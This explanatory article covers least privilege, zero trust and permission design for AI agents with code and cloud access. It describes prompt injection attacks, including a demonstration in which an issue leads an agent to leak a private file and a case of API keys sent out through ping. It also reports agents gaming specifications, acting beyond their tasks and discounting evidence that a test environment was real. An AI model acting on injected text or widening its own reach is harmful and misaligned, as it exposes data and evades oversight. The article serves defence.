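# Least privilege, separate read and write identities, and isolation for AI agents with code and cloud access

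## Agents, credentials and the principle of least privilege

An AI agent is a language model that chooses a series of actions towards a goal and carries them out with tools. In software work, those tools let it read bug reports, edit code, run commands and change cloud systems. Each of these systems gives permissions to identities, which are accounts for people or programs, and accepts a credential (a secret such as a token or key) as proof of identity. What an agent can do to an organisation therefore depends largely on which credentials it can reach.

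Least privilege is the long-standing rule that an identity's credentials should grant only the permissions its task requires, and only for as long as the task requires them. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cyber security agencies from five countries apply this rule to AI agents. They advise organisations never to give an agent unrestricted access and to use agents only for low-risk work. Using an agent to fix software is already hard to reconcile with the advice on low-risk work.

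### An organisation with 40 repositories

An invented organisation keeps its code in 40 repositories on GitHub, a code-hosting service. A repository is a folder of code with the history of every change to it. One repository is public, so anyone on the internet can read it and open an issue, which is a bug report or request in ordinary prose. The other 39 are private. The organisation's product runs in a cloud account, on computers rented from Amazon Web Services (AWS). The account is divided into staging, where engineers try changes out, and production, which customers use. An agent triages the public issues and proposes fixes.

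GitHub's *Repository roles for organizations* lists five roles that control access to a repository. Read covers viewing the code, opening issues and commenting. Triage adds labelling issues and closing those opened by other people. Write adds changing the code, merging other people's changes and editing the repository's automated workflows. Maintain adds some settings and the right to push to protected branches (versions of the code that the organisation has locked against ordinary edits). Admin adds the rest, including deleting the repository. Somebody who wants to change code usually sends a pull request, a bundle of proposed edits that waits for a person with enough permission to merge it. The Read role is enough to send one if the edits come from a fork, the contributor's own copy of the repository.

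A CI/CD (continuous integration and continuous delivery) pipeline automatically builds, tests and deploys code when a repository changes, such as after a merge. GitHub's version is GitHub Actions. According to GitHub, a file in the repository defines a workflow, an event such as a new issue or pull request starts it, and its jobs run on a runner, normally a fresh virtual machine that GitHub provides. In the example organisation, a new public issue starts an Actions job in which the agent runs, and a merge starts another job that deploys the code to staging and then to production.

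The deployment job needs a cloud role because it changes the cloud account. AWS's *IAM roles* describes a role as an identity that belongs to no single person and has no permanent password or key. A trust policy lists who may assume the role, and a permissions policy lists what the role may do. Whoever assumes it receives temporary credentials that last at most twelve hours, and gives up their own permissions while using the role.

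### One issue, from arrival to proposed fix

Suppose a stranger reports that the product's login page crashes.

| Step | Credential | System that accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The stranger opens an issue in the public repository | The stranger's own GitHub login | GitHub |
| 2. A job starts, and the agent program sends the issue's text to the language model | A key for the model service | The model's provider |
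| 3. The agent reads the login code, and a library in a private repository | The job token for the first, an organisation-wide read token for the second | GitHub |
| 4. The agent runs the tests | None beyond the runner's local user account | The runner's operating system |
| 5. The agent calls a tool that fetches error logs from staging | Temporary credentials for a cloud role | AWS |
| 6. The agent pushes its edits to a new branch and opens a pull request | The job token, with write permission | GitHub |
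| 7. A person merges the pull request, and the pipeline deploys it | The person's login, then temporary credentials for a deployment role | GitHub, then AWS |

GitHub creates the job token at the start of every job. According to GitHub, the token works only for the repository that contains the workflow, and it expires when the job finishes, or after six hours at most on GitHub's own runners. That is a fairly good default, but the token cannot read the private library, so an engineer added a second token that can read all 40 repositories. For the logs in step 5, the engineers reused the on-call staff's existing role, which can restart services and delete data in both staging and production. Both shortcuts work and took minutes to set up.

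The tests in step 4 need no credential of their own, but they are programs, and a program on the same machine as the agent can often read whatever tokens the job keeps there. GitHub and AWS cannot distinguish a test's use of a token from the agent's, because a credential works for whoever has it. Deploy keys, for example, give access to a single repository, and GitHub's page on roles warns that anyone who has the private key keeps that access even after being removed from the organisation.

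### Least privilege as stated in 1975

The classic statement of least privilege comes from *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), a tutorial by the MIT computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder. The sixth of its eight design principles is that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The first reason they give is that this limits the damage from an accident or error. It also reduces the number of privileged programs that can affect one another, so there are fewer to audit when someone suspects misuse of a privilege. They compare the principle to the military rule of "need-to-know".

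Another principle on their list, fail-safe defaults, is to start from no access and add permissions for stated reasons. A mistake in such a system tends to block something legitimate, which people notice quickly, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions tends to let something through and may go unnoticed for a long time. The organisation-wide token in the example violates this principle because it covers 38 private repositories that nobody had any reason to include.

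Saltzer and Schroeder also show why it is hard to determine what a user can reach. To find out whether a user named O'Hara could get access to file X, one must check O'Hara's permissions on X, then whether O'Hara can change the list of people who may use X, then whether O'Hara can change who may change that list, and so on. Similarly, an agent that could merge code into a repository that the pipeline deploys could change production, even if none of its own permissions applied directly to production. Engineers use the term blast radius for everything that an attacker in control of a given component could read, change or destroy, including through such indirect routes.

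### The confused deputy

A program can also do harm by using its legitimate permissions for the wrong person. In *The Confused Deputy*, Norm Hardy (1988) tells a "nearly true" story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, the program that turns source code into something a computer can run, had permission to write files in its own directory so that it could record statistics there. The directory also held the billing records. Users could choose where the compiler put its debugging output, and one of them gave the name of the billing file. The operating system checked the compiler's permission, which was valid, and let it overwrite the billing information.

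Hardy finds that the code for the debugging output was correct when it was written and became wrong later, when the staff widened the compiler's permissions. The underlying problem, Hardy writes, is that "the compiler runs with authority stemming from two sources", the user who started it and its own licence. The compiler had no way to keep the two separate. Tymshare tried a patch that let a program switch between its two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy prefers the capability, which the glossary of Saltzer and Schroeder describes as an unforgeable ticket for a particular object. The user passes the compiler a ticket for the output file instead of a file name, and nobody can pass on a ticket that they do not have.

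AWS roles are a little like the hats, since whoever assumes a role sets their own permissions aside. The agent in the example instead keeps its organisation-wide token the whole time it is reading a stranger's issue. GitHub checks the agent's token, which gives access to private repositories that the stranger cannot read.

### Prompt injection

Unlike Hardy's user, who could supply only a file name, someone who writes an issue supplies whole sentences, and the agent may treat them as orders. This is called prompt injection, in which text the agent reads causes it to follow an outsider's instructions.

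In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which a website visitor types database commands into a form. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which stop the database from interpreting the visitor's text as a command. Language models have no equivalent, because they receive the developer's instructions and the stranger's text as one sequence and predict what comes next. A job applicant can hide a line in a CV telling the screening model to approve the application, and the model may well comply. Developers can make attacks harder by marking outside text as data or training models to prioritise the developer's instructions, but David C thinks these measures may never stop them altogether. He calls the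 model an "inherently confusable deputy" and advises judging the risk as if the attacker had direct access to the agent's tools.

*GitLost* (Levi, 2026) describes a demonstration very close to the running example. Levi's team at the security company Noma tested GitHub Agentic Workflows, which runs an agent inside GitHub Actions. Their workflow read the title and body of an issue, could post a comment in reply, and had read access to the organisation's other repositories, including private ones. The team opened an issue in the public repository that looked like a routine request from a sales executive. The agent fetched a file from a private repository and posted its contents as a public comment. GitHub's guardrails against this failed after the researchers varied the wording. The leak was minor, a README file from a test repository, but the agent had read access across the organisation while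 any stranger could write to it and it could publish its replies. The engineer in the running example granted the same access to reach one library.

### Three causes of harm

An agent can do just as much damage with no attacker involved. It can make a mistake. For example, an agent asked to clear out old login sessions in staging might delete them from the production database, which its on-call role also lets it modify. It can also pursue its task in a way nobody wanted, such as deleting failing tests when told to get the tests passing. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners call this specification gaming, and give the example of an agent that is supposed to maximise a system's uptime and disables security updates to avoid the reboots.

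Some incidents involve both human error and misaligned behaviour by the model. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a Claude model, in three separate security tests, reached the internet and gained access to the real systems of three organisations. In a later assessment, Anthropic explained that the model's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. The misconfiguration was a human error, but Anthropic also judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their environment was real and recklessly continued.

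The US government's request for information on agent security (Federal Register, 2026) divides the risks differently, into three categories: attacks through data, models with deliberate backdoors, and anything an uncompromised model does wrong. A backdoor is perhaps best understood as an outsider's control over the agent, put in place before the agent is deployed.

These distinctions matter much less for limiting damage than for prevention, where better training might reduce mistakes but do nothing about a backdoor. When a request arrives, GitHub or AWS checks the credential and its permissions, and has no information about why the agent sent the request. Let *P* be the set of actions that the agent's credentials permit. Whatever prompts the agent, only actions in *P* pass those checks, so the harm cannot exceed that of the worst sequence of actions in *P*. Removing an action from *P* may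 lower that maximum but can never raise it. If the engineer replaces the organisation-wide token with one for the single library, a hostile issue can expose that library but none of the other 38 private repositories. If the cloud role can only read staging logs, AWS refuses the mistaken deletion in production and would also refuse a deliberate one.

The argument has two weak points. *P* has to include everything the agent can reach indirectly, as in O'Hara, or the ceiling is too low. The argument also covers only actions that pass through a working permission check. The Claude models got into the three organisations' systems although nobody had granted them any permissions there, so permissions must be combined with limits on where the agent runs and what it can contact.

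Telling an agent in its instructions to leave production alone does not limit what it is able to do. Saltzer and Schroeder argued more generally that a safeguard against mistakes has little value as protection if somebody can deliberately bypass it. The six agencies give an example in which an agent that installs software patches has broad write access to the file system. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The insider is outside the privileged IT group, but the agent's permissions allow the deletion, so it deletes the logs. This is why security engineers prefer to "assume breach", which means designing as if the agent were already compromised. They pair this with "zero trust", which means checking every request regardless of where it comes from or what somebody approved earlier.

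### How an agent differs from a service account

Organisations have long given programs, such as a nightly backup, their own identities, known as service accounts. An engineer can read the program's code, list the calls it makes, and grant exactly those. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar comparison with Android apps, where the developer chooses permissions from a fixed set and a reviewer can check them against the app's code. An agent has no such code to review, because it is given a task in ordinary language and works out the steps as it goes.

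In one example from Christodorescu and colleagues, a user asks an agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a code-hosting service, that the work is done. The right permissions are easy to state because the agent only needs to open that issue and write in its comment box. The user then asks for a summary of the issue. The agent no longer needs write access, and it has now read the issue, which may contain text from someone hostile. Wiping its context and working out fresh permissions would be secure, but the agent would lose what it had learned. Christodorescu and colleagues leave the choice between wiping and keeping the context as a research problem, and it is part of why the smallest sufficient set of permissions is hard to compute for an agent.

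The text an agent reads can also change what it does next, and often the user wants this. For example, an agent summarising one issue may find that it depends on a second, and summarise both. Prompt injection works through the same mechanism, so an agent may carry out hostile instructions in a file that a backup program would only copy. On this account, prompt injection differs from the useful case in where the new instruction came from and how far it changes the task, but current agents are poor at establishing where an instruction came from.

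*Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) found wide agreement among those who answered the US government that the old principles remain relevant but need adapting. David C passes on one simple adaptation from a discussion between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. In the example, an agent that has read a public issue could do only what any stranger can: read the public repository, comment, and send a pull request from a fork. It could still propose many fixes, but it could not label the issue, which takes the Triage role, or read the private library that the login code depends on.

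## Starting from the assumption that the agent is compromised

Reducing an agent's privileges to those of the stranger whose text it has just read is a special case of zero trust, which security engineers developed for office networks long before AI agents existed. Companies used to guard the edge of the network and trust anyone inside it, so an attacker who got past the edge could move easily from machine to machine. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), instead treats the network as already compromised.

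### How zero trust decides a request

Every request for a resource, wherever it comes from, passes through two components. The policy decision point decides whether to allow it, and the policy enforcement point opens or closes the connection accordingly. Rose and colleagues divide the decision point into a policy engine, which applies the organisation's rules and logs the result, and a policy administrator, which instructs the enforcement point and issues any temporary credential the session needs. The rules can depend on who is asking, what software the device runs, the time of day and whether the request fits the requester's past behaviour. When the agent in the example asks for staging logs, AWS does both jobs by comparing the request with the role's permissions and returning either the logs or an error.

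Rose and colleagues compare an "implicit trust zone" to an airport boarding area, where everybody is trusted after passing through security once. The checkpoint cannot apply further rules to people who are already past it, so the zone should be as small as possible. Zero trust therefore moves the checks closer to each resource, and access to one resource does not grant access to another. Rose and colleagues present the tenets of zero trust as an ideal that an organisation may not fully reach.

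### What changes when the agent is the suspect

Many of these checks look for impostors and infected machines. An agent that has just followed malicious instructions in an issue would still pass them, because it has its own identity, a valid token and unmodified software on a fresh runner.

The security newsletter Resilient Cyber attributes the difference to predictability. Zero trust normally assumes that a program will make the calls in its code, but even an agent's developers cannot fully predict what it will do. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) gives an example that involves no attacker. An agent that processes invoices notices that a subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and tries to renew it so it can keep working. The supplier and the amount may be within its permissions, but the renewal is a new contract that nobody asked for. A check on the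 agent's identity and spending limit would let the payment through, so to stop it, the decision point must also check the request against the agent's task.

Access also has to be checked for each action, because an agent can read a hostile instruction between one call and the next. Rose and colleagues grant access per session and accept an evaluation made only "sometime recently". The components that decide on and enforce access must both run outside the agent's process, because an attacker who controls the agent also controls anything inside that process. Resilient Cyber calls such outside controls hard boundaries, as opposed to soft ones such as instructions to the model. The agent's stated reason for a request is worthless as evidence, since the attacker may have dictated it.

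The tenets also fit awkwardly here because Rose and colleagues exclude anonymous members of the public, on whom an organisation cannot impose its internal rules. A stranger who opens an issue is such a person, yet the agent brings the stranger's text into the systems those rules cover.

### The guidance from six agencies

On 1 May 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. The five countries form the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. *Five Eyes Cybersecurity Agencies’ Careful Agentic AI Adoption Guidance Operationalized By AEGIS*, by the research firm Forrester, describes the document as the first coordinated security guidance on agents from several governments.

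The agencies sort the risks into five categories:

- Privilege risks come from access broader than the job requires. In the agencies' scenario, a procurement agent can reach finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, and can then alter contracts and approve payments while the audit log shows a trusted agent at work.
- Design and configuration risks come from the way people set the system up. For example, a support agent that checks permissions only at start-up goes on relying on old approvals after an attacker has compromised one of its components.
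- Behaviour risks include specification gaming, deception and abilities that nobody anticipated.
- Structural risks arise between connected agents, where one agent's invented answer or hostile instruction can spread to the others.
- Accountability risks arise when so many agents contribute to a decision that nobody can establish which of them caused an error.

Their requirements for identity and privilege follow NIST closely. Each agent should have its own identity and cryptographic keys, and systems should reject any agent not listed in a central registry. Credentials should expire when the job is complete, and high-impact actions should require fresh ones, issued only when needed. Agents may not change their own privileges, and agents that read should have separate roles from agents that act. A central policy decision point should check every request at runtime, which would have caught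 the support agent's stale approvals.

Besides keeping agents to low-risk work, organisations should consider whether a repetitive task needs an agent, or whether they could drop the task altogether. Until security practices and standards mature, the agencies recommend "prioritising resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". In the example, an agent that opens a pull request and waits is slower than one that deploys its own fix, but someone can close a bad pull request in seconds. Deleted data may be recoverable from a backup. Reversibility does not help against disclosure, because a leaked file cannot be recalled, so the only defence is to limit what the agent can read or where it can send it.

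Forrester expects organisations well beyond government and critical infrastructure to adopt the guidance. It also sells a framework of 39 controls that, by its own account, matches the guidance almost point for point. ITPro's *Five Eyes agencies sound alarm over risky agentic AI deployments* summarised the message as using agents only where strictly necessary. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026) reissued the advice in July. Mascellino (2026), in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, reported that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre again urged sandboxing (running agents in restricted environments), oversight and tight access controls in August.

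### Anthropic's tiers and Microsoft's roles

Anthropic's *Zero Trust for AI agents*, announced on 27 May 2026, also assumes breach, but puts more weight on the speed of attackers, because AI models have cut the time between the discovery of a vulnerability and a working attack from months to hours. The guide therefore judges each control by whether it makes an attack impossible or just tedious. For example, a limit on attempts per minute may discourage a person, but an automated attacker can keep trying.

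The guide groups controls into three tiers. Anthropic's announcement calls them Foundation, Advanced and Optimized, but Pomerium's *Understanding Anthropic's Zero Trust for AI Agents Guide* (2026), which quotes the guide, calls them Foundation, Enterprise and Advanced. Pomerium, which sells access-control software, summarises the controls roughly as follows.

| Area | Foundation | Enterprise | Advanced |
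|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Cryptographic identity and short-lived tokens | Certificates, with both ends of a connection proving who they are | Keys kept in dedicated hardware |
| Privileges | Fixed roles that deny by default | Extra permissions that lapse after the task | A new check at every action |
| Isolation | Services accept only the callers they name | A separate sandbox for each agent | Hardware protection for data in use |

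The Foundation tier is enough only for small teams, and the guide predicts that each tier's requirements will become the standard for the tier below. Permanent passwords and keys no longer qualify even for Foundation. If the organisation-wide token in the example has no expiry, it would not qualify either, even if it were replaced regularly.

The guide also has an eight-phase workflow, which SuanNi lists in *Zero Trust for AI Agents*. An organisation first settles its requirements and vets its suppliers, then defines the agent's boundaries and its defences against prompt injection. Next, it restricts the agent's tools, secures its credentials and protects its memory. In the last phase, it measures, among other things, how long an anomaly goes unnoticed and what share of alerts somebody investigates.

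Microsoft's July 2026 advice is narrower and concentrates on identity. Each agent gets its own account, a named human owner and a written purpose. Its roles each cover a small task, such as drafting a ticket, and reading and writing have separate roles. When a task needs more permissions, the agent gets them for a limited time. Every downstream system checks the agent's permissions for itself.

Microsoft describes how an agent's permissions grow. A team gives the agent a broad read-only role because that is quick. Later the team wants it to fix what it finds, and grants more access than the fix requires because nobody wants to redesign the roles. Permissions also combine across systems. An agent with access to email, files, tickets and code may look low-risk in each system separately, yet it can take information from one and act on it in another. Levi's demonstration relied on such a combination.

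The agencies and both companies agree on the technical core. An agent needs its own identity, short-lived permissions limited to one task, checks that do not depend on its cooperation, and records that connect each action to whoever authorised it. They differ mainly on how much to use agents. The agencies would restrict the tasks agents are given. Anthropic has separate tiers for organisations with more at stake, up to regulated industries and national security, and Microsoft would let access expand once the controls are in place.

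Both companies gain if customers accept that answer. Anthropic sells agents, and its announcement ends by promoting Claude Security. Microsoft sells agents, the identity service Entra, and security products such as Defender and Sentinel, so advice to give every agent a managed identity creates demand for its products. These interests don't make the controls wrong, and the agencies, which sell nothing, recommend most of the same ones. The companies' interests matter more for the question on which they differ from the agencies. The agencies may also be biased, since they lose little when a useful project never starts.

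### Criticisms and replies

The sharpest criticism of Anthropic's guide is of its scholarship. In *Zero Trust, Zero Citations*, Howard (2026) objects that the guide has no named authors or references, and shows that some of its claims are wrong. The guide traces zero trust to a 1994 doctoral thesis and then jumps to NIST in 2020, leaving out the Jericho Forum, which argued in the early 2000s against relying on the network's edge, and John Kindervag, who coined the term at Forrester. Rose and colleagues give much the same history as Howard. The guide also describes a requirement for all US federal agencies to adopt zero trust by 2027. According to Howard, civilian agencies had initial objectives for 2024, and the 2027 deadline applies to 91 activities at the Department of Defense.

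Howard still finds the security content competent and the "impossible or tedious" test worth keeping, although attackers also have to pay for their models and so cannot try forever. The mistakes about history matter for claims that a reader cannot easily check, such as where the guide draws the lines between its tiers, but not for whether a short-lived token is safer than a permanent one.

An agent can pass every identity check, stay inside its sandbox and still do damage with its legitimate access. *Anthropic's Zero Trust Agents* (2026), an essay in a newsletter on business agents, proposes execution grants to address this. Before each action, the agent requests permission from an outside authority, which decides based on the task, the data and the organisation's policy. If the authority approves, it issues a short-lived grant for that one operation, such as running the tests in a particular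 repository for the next five minutes. A separate program, not the agent, checks the grant and performs the operation. An agent that delegates work can pass on only a narrower grant.

Anthropic concedes the premise in its announcement, writing that traditional access controls "won't prevent agents from misusing legitimate permissions". The remedy is also closer to existing advice than the essay suggests, since the agencies ask for a central decision on every request and the guide's top tier checks every action. It is essentially NIST's decision point and enforcement point with more detailed rules. Grants would stop the invoice agent from renewing its subscription. They would do less if an agent in the running example, which has permission to propose a fix for the login page, proposed one with a hidden flaw. That request looks exactly like the task, so somebody still has to read the code.

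The advice to keep agents to low-risk tasks fits poorly with how organisations already use them. The agencies note in their introduction that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence. Clinton (2026), Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, reports in *Zero risk isn't the job* that an internal agent writes more than half of the code that goes into the company's pull requests. Clinton argues that a security team that refuses agents gets "shadow adoption", in which employees connect agents on their own, with no monitoring and usually no way to switch them off. OpenAI makes a similar point about controls that are too cumbersome.

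Neither company gives figures to support this, and both sell the approved alternative. It is still plausible, because employees do work around IT departments. But it only supports offering staff an approved agent, not granting that agent wide permissions. The agencies' conclusion is also milder than their introduction, since there they advise starting with low-risk tasks and deploying in stages. On that reading, the organisation could start with an agent that only reads public code and proposes changes, and would need evidence before giving it access to anything private.

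Clinton assesses each proposed agent with four questions: what untrusted content it reads, what it can do and on whose behalf, how far the damage could spread, and whether staff could see it happening. One of Anthropic's agents shows why the answers can go out of date. It helps with security incidents, and could read production logs, post in Slack and draft documents, but had no tool for changing code. In November 2025 Anthropic moved it to a newer model and changed nothing else. During an incident, the agent found the cause before any human had arrived and, on its own initiative, used Slack to ask a code-writing agent to make the repair. A person reviewed the result before it reached production.

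Clinton concludes that permissions should not depend on what today's model seems able to do, and that the controls worked. Both conclusions seem right. But Clinton also puts the agent-specific risk "near zero" when an agent reads no untrusted content. This agent read none, yet it gained use of a permission nobody had given it, by a route much like the indirect ones that Saltzer and Schroeder traced for O'Hara. An agent's blast radius therefore has to include whatever the agents it can message can do.

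Zero trust is also hard to implement. Resilient Cyber reports that most organisations are still in the first two of the four stages of the US government's zero trust maturity model, even for human users and ordinary software. Old systems and competing budgets hold them back, and agents are arriving before that work is finished. A small organisation with 40 repositories has less to change.

### A threat model for the example

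OpenAI recommends tracing the path from low-trust text to a serious effect, then finding an independent boundary that limits it. It also recommends identifying the maximum completed effect, the worst outcome an agent can produce before somebody else has to make a decision. In the example, suppose a stranger opens an issue and the agent obeys it completely for the rest of the job.

The attacker, who needs only a free GitHub account, controls the text of the issue and, once the agent has read it, everything the agent does. This includes the commands and tests it runs, its use of any credential it can find on the runner, its public comments, the code in its pull request, and the description the reviewer reads to learn what the code is for.

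The organisation trusts GitHub and AWS to check permissions correctly, its administrators to set those permissions, and the people who merge pull requests to read the code and not just the description. It trusts the model's provider to keep the organisation's data confidential, but does not count on the model to refuse a hostile request. It treats the runner as untrusted from the moment the agent starts.

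| What must hold | What enforces it | In the example so far |
|---|---|---|
| The agent cannot change or delete anything in production | AWS, through the cloud role's permissions | Fails: the on-call role can delete production data |
| New code reaches production only after a person has reviewed it | GitHub, through rules on the protected branch | Holds only if those rules also bind the job token, which can write |
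| The stranger learns nothing from the private repositories | GitHub, and limits on where the agent can send text | Fails: the agent can read all 39 and post in public |
| The agent cannot widen its own permissions | Settings that only administrators can change | Unknown: nobody has traced what the on-call role can alter |
| A stolen credential soon stops working | Expiry times at GitHub and AWS | Fails: the organisation-wide token outlives the job |
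| The agent cannot attack other organisations | Network rules outside the runner | Fails: the runner can contact any address |
| Staff can see what the agent did and stop it | Logs and controls that the agent cannot alter | Unknown: nobody has tried |

At worst, an attacker could currently destroy production data and publish every private repository before anyone at the organisation looked at the issue. If the controls in every row worked, the worst outcome would be a misleading public comment, some wasted computing time and a pull request that a reviewer has to catch.

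The third row cannot fully hold while the agent needs the private library to fix the login page. An agent that reads the library and also writes public comments can publish the library, one comment at a time if necessary. If the organisation cannot accept that risk, it must either have the agent that reads strangers' issues work without the library or have a person check that agent's comments and pull requests before they become public.

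## Finding the smallest set of permissions the task needs

Most of the failures in that threat model come from permissions that triage does not require. To remove these permissions, an engineer can list everything the agent can reach, write down what the task needs, and revoke the rest. Listing the agent's access takes the most work because much of it is indirect.

### The permission inventory

An inventory has a line for every credential, tool and data source the agent can use. OpenAI recommends recording each agent's owner and purpose, the systems and data it can reach, and the actions it can take. Each tool needs its own line because connecting one can grant far more access than its name suggests. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives the example of GitHub's MCP server, a program that offers GitHub's functions to agents through a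 standard called the Model Context Protocol. If the user signs in with an older type of token that covers repositories in general, the agent can call about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, on any repository open to that user, even though summarising one repository's open issues takes only two read-only tools.

The engineer then works out what the items give access to in combination. They start with the identities whose credentials the agent has. For each one, they add every role it could assume, every further credential it could read, every program whose code or settings it could change, and every other agent it could instruct. They repeat this for the new entries until a full pass adds nothing. This is the same check as O'Hara's. On AWS, it requires reading the trust policy of every role in the account, since any of them might allow the agent's starting role to assume that role.

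For the example organisation, the inventory looks like this.

| Item | Direct access | Where it could lead | Does triage need it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key for the model service | Sending text to the model | Large bills | Yes |
| Job token | Reading and writing the public repository | Production, if the branch rules do not bind the token | Reading, and some way to propose changes |
| Organisation-wide token | Reading all 40 repositories | Any system whose password somebody left in private code | No |
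| On-call cloud role | Restarting services and deleting data in staging and production | Every role that trusts it | No |
| Staging log tool | Reading error logs | More untrusted text, if outsiders can reach staging | Only for some bugs |
| Runner | Running programs and contacting any address | Publishing anything the agent has read | Running tests |

### From 80 grants to two

The engineer rewrites the task as separate operations on named resources, because "Fix our bugs" is too vague to derive permissions from. Triage consists of reading a new issue in the public repository, reading that repository's code, running its tests, and proposing a label, a comment or an edit.

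This section counts one operation (read or write) on one repository as one grant. An engineer in a hurry might create a single token that reads and writes all 40 repositories, which makes 40 × 2 = 80 grants. The example agent has 41 grants, with 40 reads from the organisation-wide token and one write from the job token. Triage needs one read grant, on the public repository, and a narrow route for proposing changes, in which the agent describes a change and a separate program checks and applies it. Starting from 80 grants, the engineer keeps the read grant on the public repository, replaces the write grant on that repository with the narrow route, and deletes the other 78.

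Each deleted grant is one that an attacker can't exploit through a hostile issue. This does not make the agent 40 times safer, because some grants are more dangerous than others. Permission to write to a repository that deploys to production could be worse than permission to read most of the private repositories.

The login fix needs the private library, so it is a different task with its own permission list, which contains the same two items plus one more read grant. It should run as a separate job, and only after someone decides that the bug justifies the extra access. A job that needs error logs to fix a bug gets a role that can read staging logs and nothing else.

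The engineer has to work out the permissions again whenever the task changes, and sometimes when only the tools or the model change. A read-only connector may gain a write action in an update, so OpenAI advises blocking new actions until the connector's owner has reviewed them. The incident agent that Clinton described found a new way to get code changed after a model upgrade, even though its tools were the same.

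### Harmless permissions that are dangerous together

The permissions left after removing unneeded ones can still be unsafe in combination. Christodorescu and colleagues collect 11 attacks on agents and find a violation of least privilege in six of them. In one, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code could read a project's settings file and run ping, a command that checks whether another computer responds, without asking the user. Programmers routinely do both, but the combination let a hostile instruction in a code file make the agent send API keys from the settings file off the developer's machine. Anthropic required approval for many commands that could send data out, but had mistakenly exempted ping.

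Nobody can review every combination of tools. An agent with 40 tools has 780 pairs, and some attacks need three tools. The practical alternative is to label each tool with a few dangerous properties and check the labels. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) provides the best-known set of labels: private data, untrusted content and external communication. An agent with all three can leak the private data to whoever wrote the untrusted content.

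Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) widens this into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

A session ends when the agent starts again with an empty context. If a task needs all three properties in one session, a person or some other reliable check must supervise the agent. The rule is meant to prevent an attack from getting all the way from A through B to C, on the assumption that prompt injection will sometimes succeed.

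Every pair is allowed. Meta's travel assistant reads the web and has access to the user's private details (A and B), so a person confirms each booking. Its research assistant browses freely and fills in forms (A and C), but in a browser that holds no private data. Its internal coding agent changes production systems (B and C) and reads only material from authors the company trusts. An agent may also change pairs during a session. For example, it can use the internet first, then lose the ability to communicate externally before it opens internal systems. In the running example, the triage agent with its two grants has A and C. The agent that fixes the login page with the private library has A and B, and a person must approve anything it makes public.

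Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the rule because the trifecta covers only data theft, while "changing state" also covers deletion and sabotage. The same post describes an experiment that shows why such a rule is useful. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere attacked 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaking, adjusting their attacks as they went. They got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time, and human testers defeated all 12.

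Willison later objected that Meta's diagram marks the combination of A and C as safe, even though an agent that reads untrusted input and can change things can do harm without any private data. For example, if the triage agent had no private data but could merge code into the public repository, an attacker could write an issue that leads it to add a flaw to the product. The rule covers this case only if someone has labeled the public repository a sensitive system.

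The labels are also all or nothing. An agent that can read one private library and an agent that can read all 39 private repositories both have B, so an agent can satisfy the rule while holding 38 unnecessary grants. The internal coding agent can also wreck production by mistake, without an attacker. Meta acknowledges that the rule does not address mistakes or excessive privileges, and presents it as a supplement to least privilege.

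Some legitimate work needs all three properties. Parkinson and colleagues give the example of moving private code into a public repository after the session has read untrusted text. Starting a new session does not help if the new one also needs all three. A person can approve each such case, but Meta concedes that this works poorly for background jobs, because nobody is waiting to answer.

### Why the minimum is hard to compute

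An agent has no fixed code to review, and often no developer to set its permissions. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that there is only a user, who types a request and may know nothing about security. The request "Fix the login bug" does not mention the private library, and both the user and the agent may be unaware of that dependency until the agent has read the code.

A second program could predict which permissions the task needs. It should read only the user's request, because the agent's context may contain an attacker's instructions that could steer the prediction. But it would then miss needs that appear only in that context, such as the need for a particular library. Christodorescu and colleagues suggest that assistants ask the user about gaps in the request, which would help with vague requests but less with facts the user doesn't know either.

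An agent might be left to choose the least powerful tool that works. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested how well models do this in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*. They wrote 544 simulated scenarios, each with three low-privilege and three high-privilege tools. Two other models and human reviewers checked that each tool was enough for the task. The low-privilege tools sometimes returned temporary faults unrelated to permissions, such as connection errors. A model failed if, within five turns, it used a high-privilege tool before trying all three low-privilege ones.

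Six of 11 models failed in more than 30% of scenarios. The worst, the small open model Qwen3-8B, failed in 64.9%, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Errors made failures more common. GPT-5.2 chose a high-privilege tool immediately in only 5 scenarios, but did so after trying one low-privilege tool in 13 and after trying two in 35. Infrastructure tasks had some of the highest failure rates, which is a concern for agents with cloud access. Newer models may well do better, but even a failure rate of a few percent would mean many failures over thousands of jobs, and none of these scenarios included an attacker.

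### Testing a permission by removing it

Nobody can reliably predict the smallest set of permissions a task needs, so one can try to measure it instead. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this for rule files, the documents in a repository that tell coding agents about its conventions and procedures. An attacker who can edit a rule file can use it to request access that the task does not need.

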